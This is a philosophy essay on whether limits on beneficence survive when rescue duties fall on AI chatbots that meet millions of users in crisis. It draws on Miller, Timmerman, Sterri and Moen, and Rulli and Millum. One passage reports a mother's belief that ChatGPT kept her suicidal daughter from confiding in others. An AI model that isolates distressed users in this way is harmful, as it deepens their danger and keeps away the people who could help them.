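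Urgency is how little time is left before help will be too late, and severity is how bad the harm will be. They often go together in stories about a child drowning in a pond, but a need can be severe without being urgent, or urgent without being as severe. Suppose an infection will kill a man in ten years unless he begins treatment within the next two. His need is as severe as the drowning child's because he could die, but it isn't urgent yet. A woman who will lose a fingertip unless a surgeon operates this afternoon has an urgent but much less severe need.

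The best argument that urgency matters is that time pressure removes the alternatives. While the man has two years, his family can raise money, a charity can take up his case, or his government can start to provide the drug, so a passer-by who does nothing today hasn't left him to die. At the pond, waiting for someone else means letting the child drown. Bauhn relies partly on this difference when he says that starvation isn't a sudden danger that one individual can avert, but often the end of a long process in which people have lost their political rights. He assigns governments the main responsibility for preventing it.

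Urgency may matter mostly because it can leave only one person able to help. It seems to matter less when many other people can still act in time. After an earthquake abroad, people under the rubble may have two days to live, and a relief agency may need money within hours. Yet millions of people hear the agency's appeal, and most of us don't think each of them must give as much as they would have to sacrifice to save a child dying in front of them.

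The man with the infection also shows that the distinction is unstable. His need becomes urgent on the last day of the second year, although he has been at risk of the same death all along. It would be strange if he had almost no claim on a stranger for two years and then gained an overriding one overnight, especially if treatment would have been easier to arrange earlier.

Ongoing problems such as poverty and disease also include urgent cases at every moment. A famine or a disease can last for decades, but a child with severe malaria may have only a day or two to live. A rescue exception based on urgency alone would therefore cover much of the general aid that the limit was supposed to govern.

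### Does an emergency have to be rare?

Emergencies might differ from ongoing need simply because helpers seldom meet them. Miller uses rarity to reassure people who fear that a duty to rescue would restrict their freedom. The burden is small, and it is widely spread because anyone might have to rescue somebody nearby. Where many people are likely to need rescue, he would give the job to paid professionals. Woollard relies on rarity more heavily, because she chooses her criteria for personal involvement to cover cases a person can expect to face rarely, if ever.

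Neither of them needs to say that an event must be rare to be an emergency, and that would be a mistake. Rulli and Millum (2016) observe that clinicians and health researchers frequently have opportunities to rescue people. The hundredth cardiac arrest a nurse treats is as much an emergency as the first, and although cardiac arrests are common for her, the patient has probably never had one before. Rarity doesn't create a duty either. An extremely rare disease that progresses slowly isn't an emergency just because a doctor will see it only once in her career.

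The rarity of such encounters makes the duty to rescue bearable. It can help justify a general rule that people must rescue whoever they come across, but it isn't part of the claim that the child in the pond has to be rescued. She can reasonably ask why it should matter to her how many other children this passer-by has met.

In Woollard's case of Never-Ending Ponds, as in Cullity's nightmare scenario, rescues are common. You have already made substantial sacrifices to save many drowning children. Today you see another, surrounded by people doing nothing, and you keep walking. Woollard thinks you need not make a substantial sacrifice every time, so you may sometimes refuse.

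Pummer and Crisp use this concession against Woollard. If past sacrifices can eventually excuse a person from a rescue, they say, we can avoid Singer's extreme demands by letting people stop when they have done enough, without giving any special importance to nearness, sole ability or personal encounter. But a single total would bring back the problem of Alice, which Woollard avoids by not counting donations towards the limit on rescues. To keep donations and rescues separate, she still needs features that define a rescue and justify treating it differently.

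The features explain different parts of our reaction to the pond, and each runs into trouble when it has to mark the boundary by itself:

| Feature | What it explains | Hardest counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Sole ability to help | Why the duty falls on this person | Others could save the child but certainly won't |
| Personal encounter | Why walking away seems appalling | The victim is unconscious |
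| Personal space | Why being close could bring responsibility | A swimmer is drowning a hundred yards away |
| Determinacy | Why the helper has no choice about what to do | A charity's letter names one child, one payment and a deadline |
| Urgency | Why the helper can't leave it to others or wait | A distant child has a day to live, and millions could pay for treatment |
| Rarity | Why an open-ended duty is usually bearable | A nurse treats her hundredth cardiac arrest |

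## Whether every unmet need becomes a rescue for an AI system connected to everyone

A nurse may treat a hundred cardiac arrests, but she has a limited number of patients and someone else takes over when her shift ends. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has neither limit. If features such as nearness and contact turn a serious need into an emergency, a system with those connections to everyone may have to treat every serious need as an emergency. The rescue exception would then cover so much that Murphy's fair share or Hooker's cap would no longer restrict anything.

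### The argument in steps

The expansion argument has three premises and draws two conclusions from them:

1. The limit on beneficence does not apply to emergencies.
2. A serious need is an emergency for a particular helper when certain features connect that helper to the person in need, such as nearness, salience, a personal encounter or sole ability to help.
3. Those features connect an AI helper to everyone in serious need whom it can help.
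4. So every serious need that an AI helper can meet is an emergency for it.
5. So the limit never excuses an AI helper from meeting a serious need that it can meet.

The conclusions follow from the three premises. An AI system would have to meet only the needs it is able to meet, so a chatbot that can only exchange text wouldn't have to pay anyone's rent. But a system that can also fill in forms, make phone calls or spend money can meet many more needs, so its obligations would grow as companies add tools.

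The argument is a reconstruction. Its first two premises come from the debate about human rescuers, and the third applies them to a new kind of helper. AI ethicists have often asked related questions instead. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) reports that roughly half of the published frameworks for ethical AI don't mention beneficence, and *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) also finds that people often overlook it. Where *Beneficent Intelligence* explains what benefiting people would involve, it concentrates on those who interact with a system and leaves out everyone else.

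*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) quotes the question "Who, then, in law, is my neighbour?" from the British negligence case *Donoghue v Stevenson* to ask what developers owe the users of AI systems that act on their own. The answer concerns precautions against foreseeable harm, as when a food manufacturer must take care not to poison its customers. A duty to rescue also covers dangers that the rescuer had no part in creating.

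### Miller's drone operator

The nearest precedent is a short passage in David Miller's *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*. A drone operator sees someone in danger through a remote camera and could save them by steering the drone. He has the only drone in the area, so the victim depends on him as completely as a drowning bather depends on the only swimmer on the beach. Miller says that if we think the operator has a duty to rescue, we must either revise what it means to be close to someone or accept that the duty doesn't always require closeness.

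Miller adds that if such cases became common, we might interpret the duty more broadly. Until then, he thinks closeness is a good indicator that a victim depends on a particular rescuer, "at least for individual agents". A company with a popular chatbot isn't an individual agent, and people in danger already write to its product every day, so neither of his conditions for relying on closeness seems to hold.

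But a wider duty can still have a boundary. Suppose a company flies 100,000 camera drones over a country, and every day its operators see 500 people trapped in rivers, burning cars or snowdrifts. The operators then face 500 rescues a day. The drones also film the homes of many tenants who can't afford heating, but filming those homes doesn't turn the tenants' poverty into a rescue. Miller's remark therefore supports a large increase in the number of rescues, but gives much less support to the claim that every need is a rescue.

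Miller's reason for requiring closeness also fits an AI helper badly. He argues that if severe harm and a modest sacrifice were enough to create the duty, wherever the victim was, so many people might come to depend on the helper that she could lose much of her freedom. A chatbot doesn't give up evenings or savings when it answers someone. The freedom at stake belongs mostly to the company that pays for the system, the staff who review its conversations and the users whose conversations they read.

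Miller argues that Kamm's example of a person whose arms stretch across India is an unreliable guide to the world we live in, because such powers would revolutionise our understanding of moral agency. Conversely, our reactions to a lone passer-by at a pond may not tell us what to require of a system holding millions of conversations, which is a reason to check the features one at a time.

### Does an AI helper have these connections to everyone?

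The third premise is easiest to support by considering distance. A user in Lagos is as near to a chatbot as a user in London, in any sense that affects whether it can help them. If we follow Kamm and measure from the helper's means, the system is close to every user, and to anyone standing beside them, because the user has a phone in hand. It is far from nearly everyone if we measure from the data centre. On either measure, a user with chest pain is no nearer than one who wants a soup recipe, so we can't use distance to tell which of them has an emergency.

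The company that builds an AI system largely decides which signs of danger are salient to it, whereas a person beside a pond can hardly help noticing a scream. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a time when OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. By May 2026, the company was working on recognising risks that become clear only over the course of a conversation, but this work covered only self-harm and harm to others. A family made drowsy by a gas heater fits neither category, although a capable model may well spot the danger anyway.

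If a need counted as an emergency whenever it was salient, a company could create duties by making its detector more sensitive and remove them by making it less sensitive. Depending on the setting, every user could have an emergency or none could. Having no emergencies would be especially convenient for the company, but Miller gives us a reason to reject that result. He says a rescuer may not handcuff himself to a nearby tree to avoid having to save someone. He also suggests we may owe it to other people not to make ourselves incapable of rescue, and perhaps to learn basic skills such as first aid.

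A company that knew people in danger were writing to its product and switched off detection to avoid the trouble would resemble the man at the tree. So the company should make a reasonable effort to recognise emergencies. But this presupposes that we can define an emergency without referring to the detector's settings, and a need doesn't become an emergency merely because an engineer could make the system flag it.

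The criterion of personal encounter separates users from everyone else, since a user who types that they can't breathe properly is asking for help and waiting for an answer. But I doubt this is an encounter in Miller's sense, because he requires the rescuer to recognise the victim as a person in need, and many people doubt that software recognises anybody. Neville (2025) argues in *When Help Isn’t Fully Human* that people in crisis want to be heard by someone capable of emotional understanding, which a chatbot can only simulate. He cites an Australian survey in which about half the respondents said they would be less likely to use a crisis service if they knew it relied on automated technology.

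Neville also notes that some people who confide in chatbots do feel heard. And if the duty belongs to the company, the software's understanding matters less. The company has invited the public to write to its product, so it can't treat a plea for help as something it happened to overhear.

None of this applies to people who never write to the system. In a given week, even a chatbot with 1.2 billion users has no contact with about seven billion people, many of them in serious need. If a rescue requires an encounter, the third premise is false for most of humanity.

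The system is seldom the only helper either. Someone with chest pain can call an ambulance, and someone behind on the rent can see a debt adviser. But some people tell only the system. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist didn't know how badly she was suffering. She had described it to ChatGPT over several months, in nearly 1,800 pages of exchanges. The chatbot recommended a crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it.

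Her family and her therapist were much better placed to help her than a chatbot was, but they didn't have the information. In cases like this, only the system, or the company behind it, can bring in someone who could help. That narrow sole ability supports a duty to try to connect the user with other people, but it doesn't show that the system must provide everything she needs from them.

Rottenberg's mother believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to others. If she is right, the company had a further reason to act, because its product had made the danger worse. This reason falls under the duty of care that *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* describes, and no limit on helping strangers would excuse a company from that duty.

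Sole ability covers many more people if we use Bauhn's looser test, which counts help as necessary whenever nobody else is going to give it. Suppose a user is entitled to a disability benefit she has never heard of, and nobody else will mention it. The system could tell her in two sentences. Ignorance of this sort is common and a chatbot can correct it very easily, so a defender of the third premise could rely heavily on such cases.

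A user who has missed out on a benefit can usually apply next week, but a user with chest pain may be dead by then. That difference in urgency remains no matter how many people are in contact with the system.

Determinacy separates rescues from other needs less reliably. Most people who want to relieve poverty don't know what to do or for whom. But a chatbot that has a tenant's income, address and rent arrears may be able to work out that he should send a particular form to a particular office by Friday. It can turn a vague need into a definite act, as the hospital did with its letter about Daniel, and it can do this for any number of users. As systems get better at planning, they will make more needs determinate without making the harm any more imminent.

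Whether the third premise holds also depends on how the features combine. If nearness were enough by itself, every user's serious need would be an emergency. If all the features were necessary, the user with chest pain wouldn't count, since an ambulance crew can help him too. Both results are hard to believe, and Woollard's criteria avoid them because any one criterion is normally enough, but only in a crisis. A sensible test would therefore be whether severe harm is imminent and, if so, whether anything connects this helper to this person. A chatbot has some connection to all its users, but most of them aren't in a crisis.

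But Woollard chose those criteria to cover rare cases, and a system with a billion users constantly encounters cases that meet them. The criteria may still describe rescues correctly, but they no longer keep the burden small.

### Four people in need

The first case is a man who tells a chatbot that he has had a crushing pain in his chest for twenty minutes and asks whether it could be indigestion. He may be having a heart attack, and delay could kill him, so the system clearly should tell him to call an ambulance now. Other people could also rescue him, but the system may be the only one he has consulted so far. Almost any account of emergencies should count this as a rescue. The rescue also has an end, because the system has little left to do once the paramedics arrive.

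In another case, a woman tells the system that she is planning to kill herself and that nobody else knows. She is in contact with the system, her life is at stake, and there may be no one else who can help. But the time left to help her and the right response are both less certain than in the first case. Some people act within an hour of forming a plan, while others live with suicidal thoughts for years. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who rated chatbot replies to people in mental distress agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

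That uncertainty is about how to help her, so it isn't a reason to do nothing. A lifeguard who is unsure whether to throw a rope or swim out still has to do one of them. A user with a plan to kill herself needs rescuing by any reasonable standard. Someone who has felt hopeless for years but is in no immediate danger is harder to classify and may need steady support more than a rescue.

The third user asks for cheap recipes and mentions that she skips dinner most days so that her children can eat. Her need is serious, and the system knows about it. But the harm builds up over months, many people and agencies could help, and no single act would solve the problem. The system should still mention food banks and benefits along with the recipes. It can do so as part of ordinary beneficence, without treating her case as a rescue. Adding a few sentences takes so little effort that even a strict limit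 on helping would hardly ever excuse the system from doing it.

Treating her poverty as a case for rescue would make a difference only if helping her took a lot of time or money. Suppose the company could lift her out of poverty by having its staff spend forty hours on her appeals, or by sending her £3,000. If this were a rescue, the company would have to help her however much it had already done for other people. If her poverty is an ongoing need, the company can point to a limit on how much it must do. It seems right for the limit to apply here, since the company can't do the same for everyone in her position.

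But her situation can change. If she writes a month later that her son is diabetic, his insulin has run out and she has no money for more, he needs help within hours. A poor family can therefore go from ongoing need to an emergency in one evening, and an AI helper that talks to millions of poor families will hear from many of them during emergencies.

The fourth person has never used a chatbot. He is a fisherman drifting out to sea with a dead engine and no working radio. An AI system with web access could work out that he is missing by combining the harbour's public log, a weather report and a photograph his brother posted that morning. It would have to look for this information unprompted, because nobody has asked it anything.

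Miller thinks we have no duty to go where rescues are likely, and before the search nothing connects the system to this man. Someone could object that refusing to run a web search is like keeping your eyes shut, because the search takes a machine far less effort than patrolling a beach takes a person. This is a good argument for running such searches, but it applies equally to searching for undiagnosed cancers and unclaimed pensions. It is therefore an argument from general beneficence, the duty that the fair-share limit restricts. Searching would also mean going through information about people who never asked for help.

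Once a search has found the fisherman, his case is like the drone operator's. The system can alert the coastguard, nobody else has noticed, and he may not survive the night. So the number of rescues an AI helper faces depends partly on how hard its operators look. That gives them a regrettable incentive to look less, but it is no stranger than a sea swimmer meeting more drowning people than someone who stays at home.

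| Person in need | In contact with the system? | Severe harm imminent? | Definite act available? | Is it a rescue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User having a heart attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User planning suicide | Yes | Often | Partly | Yes |
| User in chronic poverty | Yes | Not usually | Seldom | Only if a crisis develops |
| Fisherman adrift | No | Yes | Only once someone finds him | Only once someone finds him |

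A company can also learn about non-users from a user's conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, a user described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, and the company considered telling the police, but management decided against it. Months later, the user became the prime suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

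The warning reached the staff through their own product, so they didn't have to search for it. But they didn't know who was in danger, or whether anyone was, and such messages are easier to read correctly after a shooting than before one. Still, if a user names a victim and a time, it would be odd to say that the company owes the victim nothing because he has no account. So a personal encounter isn't always necessary, and some of the seven billion people who never write to the system can need rescuing too. But a warning to its operators about one of these people doesn't connect the system to all of them.

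### How many users are in crisis

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that around 0.15% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In August 2026, NPR applied the first figure to 900 million weekly users and calculated that more than 1.35 million people a week were expressing suicidal plans or intent to the chatbot.

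ChatGPT has grown since then. In December 2026, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* relayed a Bloomberg report that it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users. If the share has stayed the same, the calculation is:

**1,200,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,800,000 users a week**

This figure is an extrapolation. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially, because the conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement have a large effect. It also accepts some false positives to miss fewer real cases. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) reports that the user base grew by 200 million in two months, and the new users may not resemble the old ones. If the true share is half of OpenAI's estimate, the number is 900,000 a week, and if it is double, 3.6 million.

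Applying the second figure in the same way gives 840,000 users a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people belong to both groups, so the combined total is between 1.8 million (if the larger group includes everyone in the smaller one) and 2.64 million (if the groups don't overlap). Users facing heart attacks, faulty heaters or violent partners would add to that total.

Even the lower total is about three people every second, so in less than a second ChatGPT encounters as many emergencies as someone who meets two in a lifetime.

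On the same estimate, however, 99.85% of weekly users show no explicit sign of suicidal planning or intent. If other kinds of emergency were ten times as common and never overlapped with this one, more than 98% of users would still not be having an emergency in a given week. The third premise is that an AI helper has the emergency-making connections to everyone in serious need, so the small share of users in an emergency counts against that premise only if many of the others are in serious need. Many surely are, since a billion people include a great many who are poor, chronically ill or lonely.

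### What this does to the total demand

For a human, emergencies add almost nothing to the total demand, D = L + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ), where L is the fair-share limit and each e is the cost of one rescue. If the limit is £20,000, two rescues at £50 each make up about half of one per cent of the total.

For an AI helper, the extrapolated 1.8 million users a week comes to 93.6 million emergencies a year. This treats each flagged user as one emergency a week, so it counts someone who is suicidal for a month about four times, and it includes people OpenAI's systems flagged by mistake. The other numbers are invented. Suppose the company sets aside £100 million a year for general aid. In one version, helping means only a careful reply that costs a penny in computing. In the other, a trained person also spends ten minutes on each case, which brings the cost to about £5.

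| Helper | Limit on general aid (L) | Emergencies (n) | Cost of each (e) | Total demand (D) | Share due to emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, over a lifetime | £20,000 | 2 | £50 | £20,100 | 0.5% |
| AI helper, one year, reply only | £100 million | 93.6 million | £0.01 | £100.9 million | 0.9% |
| AI helper, one year, with human review | £100 million | 93.6 million | £5 | £568 million | 82% |

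When an AI system can help just by replying, each emergency takes so little effort that their enormous number barely matters, and the rescue exception is about as easy to bear as it is for a human being. But the exception takes up most of the budget when people have to be involved. Spending ten minutes on each of 1.8 million users would take 300,000 hours a week, or 7,500 reviewers working forty hours each.

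A company that wants to do more than reply to users in crisis will soon need staff. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that can alert a friend or relative the user has chosen, but only after trained staff have reviewed the conversation, which they aim to do in under an hour. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that must review millions of messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. Referring users to crisis helplines shifts the work to other people. Neville points out that many helplines are already underfunded, understaffed and overwhelmed, and some use automated tools to decide which callers a human counsellor should speak to first.

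### Many rescues, or every need?

The modest version of the expansion argument is that an AI helper faces so many genuine emergencies that an open-ended duty to rescue could become very demanding. The strong version is that every serious need the helper can meet is an emergency. If one weekly user in ten were in serious ongoing need (an invented figure), the strong version would raise the number of rescues from 1.8 million a week to at least 120 million.

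The modest version succeeds without the third premise. It needs only the claim that severe and imminent dangers reach the system in very large numbers, which is hard to deny given OpenAI's own estimates. Even if those estimates were ten times too high, the true figure would still be 180,000 people a week.

The strong version fails because the man with chest pain still needs help more urgently than the woman who skips dinner, and because nothing yet connects the system to the fisherman. Its defenders could reply that urgency doesn't matter, since a death from malnutrition next year is as bad as a death from a heart attack tonight, and telling someone about a benefit might prevent the death from malnutrition just as surely. The earlier example of a man whose infection will kill him in ten years lends this reply some support.

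But if urgency, contact and the other features don't matter morally, the second premise is false, and the expansion argument loses the step that was supposed to set AI systems apart. It then reduces to Singer's argument, which applies to anyone with money to give and doesn't rely on a rescue exception. If the features do matter, most of the needs an AI helper could meet lack some of them. Either way, being connected to everyone doesn't turn every need into a rescue.

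The rescue exception is still a problem for defenders of limits because it has no ceiling. People could accept that because they expected to use the exception only a few times, but an AI helper uses it about three times a second. A company could keep paying for this indefinitely if each use cost a penny, but at £5 each it would need some way to decide how much it owes the next person who writes.

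## Ways to limit rescue duties when emergencies are constant

Philosophers disagree about what a rescuer owes when emergencies never stop. Some say she may stop once she has sacrificed enough. Others say she owes help only against dangers that people can sensibly insure one another against, or that constant emergencies are the responsibility of people with a defined role. Singer and Unger think it is a mistake to limit the duty at all. All of these philosophers had human beings in mind, and some of their answers suit a company's chatbot much better than others.

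### A limit on rescues as well as donations

In *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown*, Timmerman describes Lisa, whose bank calls to say that hackers are taking $200 from her account every five minutes and won't stop until she comes in person. The bank will not refund her, and if the account is emptied, it will seize her belongings. The bank is a short walk away, but on the way she finds hundreds of shallow ponds, each with a small child drowning in it. Pulling out one child takes about five minutes. Once she enters the bank, every child still in the water will drown. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life.

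An hour at the ponds saves twelve children and costs Lisa $2,400. Under Singer's principle, she could stop to go into the bank only when she had just enough money left for a healthy life. Since there are more children to save every day, she could never rebuild her savings beyond that. Timmerman thinks she may morally spend at least one evening at the theatre in the eighty years she has left. This is enough for his argument because a single permissible evening shows that people don't always have to prevent something terrible whenever they could do so without giving up anything nearly as important.

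Lisa's case also suggests why the original pond example persuades so many readers. They assume that the man hasn't spent his life pulling children out of ponds and won't have to do it again tomorrow. They agree that he must ruin his clothes once, but that doesn't commit them to thinking he must do it a thousandth time.

A convinced consequentialist can insist that Lisa must stay at the ponds, and that our reluctance to say so is an unreliable intuition. Timmerman replies that if we can't trust our reaction to Lisa's case, we can't trust our reaction to Singer's pond either, and then the pond doesn't support Singer's principle. This is a good reply to anyone who argues from the pond, but it doesn't answer someone who finds the principle plausible in its own right, as Singer may.

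Timmerman gives no figure for how many children Lisa must save. He is inclined to say a great many, though far fewer than Singer requires. He also thinks people in rich countries owe as much to aid agencies as Lisa would owe at the ponds. Treating donations and rescues alike keeps his view simple, but it brings back the problem of Alice. Woollard avoids that problem by letting only repeated crises, not donations, excuse someone from a rescue.

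Both limits still face the objection that the child in the next pond is in as much danger as the one Lisa has just rescued. In *The ethics of emergencies*, Sterri and Moen (2020) suggest that we must save a drowning child no matter how many we have already saved.

Pummer (2023), in *Frequent Rescues*, offers a way to excuse Lisa without implying that the child's life matters less. He distinguishes reasons that require people to do something from reasons that permit them not to. The child's danger can give Lisa an equally strong requiring reason every time, while her reasons that permit refusing grow stronger. Those reasons are the sacrifice each rescue involves and her interest in running her own life, and features of her life as a whole can amplify both. So five minutes and $200 may be far too little to justify refusing once, yet enough on the ten-thousandth occasion, although she must still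 take some of the opportunities to help.

If that is why Lisa may stop, a cap on rescue duties suits people better than chatbots. Unless a chatbot turns out to have interests of its own, any permission for it to refuse has to be based on the interests of the people who work on it, such as reviewers who need a break from reading about suicide.

A cap on the number of people helped would also have absurd results. An extrapolated 1.8 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the company decided that helping a million of them was enough, and they wrote at a steady rate from Monday morning, the system would reach its limit on Thursday evening and anyone who wrote later that week would get no help.

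A defender of caps would say that the company should instead limit its spending, reply to everybody, and save its reviewers for the people in most danger. That policy is sensible, but it distributes help according to need, whereas Lisa's limit depends on how much she has already lost, regardless of which child comes next.

### Emergencies as mutual insurance

Sterri and Moen start from the familiar contrast between rescuing someone from a pond and donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, and suppose that saving a life costs $3,000 either way. They ask what people gain from having a norm of rescue, rather than looking for something special about ponds.

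Their model is ordinary insurance. If thieves take one car in every hundred each year and a car costs $10,000, a hundred owners can each pay $100 a year to replace the stolen one. Nobody would gain from insuring against dirty cars. Every owner would claim, so there would be no risk to share, and owners would stop trying to keep their cars clean if washing were free, which insurers call moral hazard. Insurance works best against large losses that people can't foresee and can't easily fake.

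Some dangers fit this description but leave no time for a contract. A woman choking in a restaurant can't negotiate with the people at the next table. On Sterri and Moen's account, people therefore insure one another informally. Each person contributes by being willing to step in when someone needs urgent help, and in return others will step in for her. Someone who walks past the pond is trying to benefit from this protection without contributing to it. That would explain why we condemn her more harshly than a person who ignores a charity.

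The account also limits what a rescuer has to do. Suppose a driver stops for a man who has broken his leg in a crash, and the hospital is fifteen minutes out of her way. The man, a chief executive, asks her to take him to a business meeting instead, which is only a ten-minute detour and, he argues convincingly, more important. She is allowed to refuse, because the scheme covers getting people out of danger, and covering their appointments as well would burden its members too much. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* makes a similar point about the Good Samaritan, who bandaged a wounded stranger and then paid his bill at an inn. The duty to rescue alone didn't require him to do that much.

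Sterri and Moen are reluctant to cap the money a rescuer might lose. They want a rule that people can follow in seconds, without calculating their possible losses, and they would have the community repay large losses afterwards. They treat the loss of a limb differently because nobody can repay it.

Chronic need mostly falls outside the scheme. People can see in advance that a family will need bed nets against malaria, anyone with money could pay for them, and the family will still be poor once it has them. If well-off people had to drop everything whenever they learned of someone in poverty, they would always be responding to emergencies and would be bad friends, parents and colleagues. Sterri and Moen would leave constant, predictable needs mainly to institutions. They allow that people may have a separate duty of beneficence to give a substantial part of their income to charity, so their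 account limits only the duty to rescue.

The obvious objection is that what the policy covers depends on who chooses it. A well-off person gains little by insuring strangers against poverty. But Sterri and Moen suggest that one way to justify the scheme is to ask what people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Someone who might turn out to be desperately poor would want cover against poverty at least as much as against drowning.

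Sterri and Moen can answer that she would want both but would choose to provide them in different ways. Bystanders are good at pulling people out of ponds, but health services need taxes and permanent staff. This division of labour is reasonable where the institutions exist. Where they have collapsed, a sick child has to depend on the separate duty of beneficence, and people have long disagreed about how much that duty can require.

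People at risk may have duties too. In *The Duty to Take Rescue Precautions*, Rulli and Wendler argue that people should take reasonable steps to avoid needing rescue. They apply this to some of the uninsured in the United States, where clinicians must give emergency care even to people who can't pay. But few people would leave a careless swimmer to drown, and a duty to take precautions doesn't settle what a rescuer should do once someone is in danger.

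The veil of ignorance explains better than mutual benefit why an AI helper belongs to this scheme. People who didn't know whether they would one day have a heart attack alone at night would want the chatbot on their phone to tell them to call an ambulance, whether or not the chatbot got anything in return. If the duty rested only on mutual benefit, an AI would have no reason to join, because it would never need rescue itself. Miller's tourist would also have little reason to rescue a stranger abroad, though she surely has a duty to.

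It may be more natural to think of the company as the insurer and its users as the policyholders. A car insurer handles thefts every day, but each theft is still a rare misfortune for the driver, just as a cardiac arrest is for a patient whose nurse has treated many others. Sterri and Moen also want emergencies to be rare for rescuers, but only so that nobody has to keep abandoning what they are doing, and a chatbot can answer one person without abandoning another.

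The premium would also be small. At the hypothetical £5 a case, human review of 93.6 million cases a year would cost £468 million. That is 39p a year for each of 1.2 billion users, or £4.68 a year each if only 100 million paying subscribers covered it. These figures leave out the cost to the ambulance services and crisis lines that receive the referrals.

The condition that claims should be hard to fake is more difficult to meet, because typing that you are in danger is much easier than a child keeping up a pretence of drowning in front of someone. This hardly matters while the system only gives out the number of a crisis line, since nobody gains much by lying to get it. If the company offered money or an hour with a counsellor, some people would invent emergencies. The scheme therefore works best when the help is of little use to anyone who doesn't need it.

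Sterri and Moen's reasoning also suggests that informal insurance is the wrong arrangement for a company this large. The company can't predict who will be in crisis next week, but it can estimate fairly well how many people will be. Sterri and Moen would usually leave such a steady, foreseeable need to an institution.

### Lifeguards and dispatchers

Miller would give the job of rescue to paid professionals, such as lifeguards and helicopter crews, where many people are likely to need it. *Rescuing the duty to rescue* (Rulli and Millum, 2014) develops a similar idea for medicine, where the ordinary duty of easy rescue quickly produces many obligations. For example, researchers in sub-Saharan Africa can cheaply treat a participant who arrives with cerebral malaria, even if they are studying something else. They could treat her neighbours just as cheaply, and people who have never been there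 could send money for the same drugs.

An institution such as a public health service is responsible for a particular population, so it puts that population's needs first. It also has a different reason for stopping than Lisa, who puts her own interests ahead of a child's life when she leaves the ponds for the theatre. A health service that turns down a very expensive treatment can be protecting other patients who have a claim on the same money.

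In 1987, Oregon's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant for Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia. He died, and the case caused widespread outrage. The state's later reforms still prioritised extending basic care to many people over paying for costly procedures for a few. Rulli and Millum think the state might have been justified in refusing such transplants, and that the doctor of a patient like Coby might also have been justified in fighting for one. Similarly, firefighters shouldn't have to check a budget before they answer a call, because someone else has already decided how much the town will spend on fire engines.

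This division of labour could suit an AI helper. The company would decide in advance how many reviewers to employ, taking all its users into account. The system would then respond to each person in danger without calculating whether helping that person was good value for money.

Professional rescuers have stricter duties than passers-by, but mostly within their jobs. A lifeguard must do more than other people for a struggling swimmer, but has the same duty as anyone else to someone trapped in a burning building. An emergency dispatcher is a closer comparison for a chatbot, since she also helps people she can't reach in person. She has to answer whoever calls, find out where they are and send the right crew. After forty calls, she can't refuse the next one on the grounds that she has done her share. But she doesn't have to phone every house in the district to look for emergencies, and she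 goes home at the end of her shift. If there are too many calls for the dispatchers to handle, the emergency service should hire more of them.

On this model, an AI helper would have to respond to every serious danger it recognised in a conversation, however many it had already dealt with that day. Its post would limit where it had to look for emergencies, so it would not have to search harbour logs for fishermen adrift.

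The weakness of this answer is that, without outside rules, the company decides what the chatbot's role is. It could call its product a writing tool and decide that the product has no duty to help a user who reports chest pain. Rulli and Millum base professional duties on a profession's history, an implicit contract with society and the individual's choice to take on the role. A chatbot has very little history and did not choose its role, and people still disagree about what it is for. Rulli and Millum concede that even the role of a medical researcher remains contested.

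But taking a job doesn't cancel the duties everyone has. Rulli and Millum's professionals still have to carry out easy rescues when they are off duty or outside their field. A company that sells a writing tool would therefore still have to make it warn a user who was plainly describing a heart attack. The defined role adds duties to this minimum, such as staffing a review team or testing how reliably the system spots danger.

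The law doesn't leave businesses entirely free to define their relationships. Weinrib (1980), in *The Case for a Duty to Rescue*, explains that the common law imposed no general duty to rescue, so a man could watch a stranger drown and refuse to throw him a rope within reach. There were exceptions for special relationships, such as those between a ship's captain and the crew, a carrier and its passengers, and a proprietor and customers, and courts had been adding to the list. A chatbot company's relationship with its users looks more like a proprietor's with customers than like that of two strangers, although a court might not treat it that way.

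Weinrib also discusses an English case from 1855 about a man who dug a hole in a highway and left it unlit. A traveller was hurt passing it in his carriage at night. The digger argued that he had only failed to put up a lamp, just like everyone else who hadn't put one there. The court treated the digging and the missing lamp as a single act. Likewise, if a chatbot has encouraged a user to hide his despair from his family, its maker can't call itself a bystander who failed to help.

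Assigning rescue duties to particular posts still leaves out people whom nobody has the job of rescuing. Rulli and Millum consider a participant in a malaria study in Mali who is found to have a severe heart defect that no hospital in the country can treat. Flying her abroad for surgery might cost more than the researchers are obliged to pay. They can still press for a health system that could treat the next patient, and Rulli and Millum think that well-run institutions would make many rescues unnecessary. This is good long-term advice, and an AI company could follow it by helping to fund crisis services, but it doesn't help the woman with the heart defect.

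### Giving up the limit

Singer and Unger would not look for a limit of this kind. Singer, in a 2009 passage that Timmerman quotes, would let parents stop giving once another gift would leave them unable to afford an adequate education for their children. Unger thinks it is seriously wrong not to send charities "nearly all your worldly wealth". On their view, Lisa's bad luck makes her life terrible but doesn't give her the right to let children drown.

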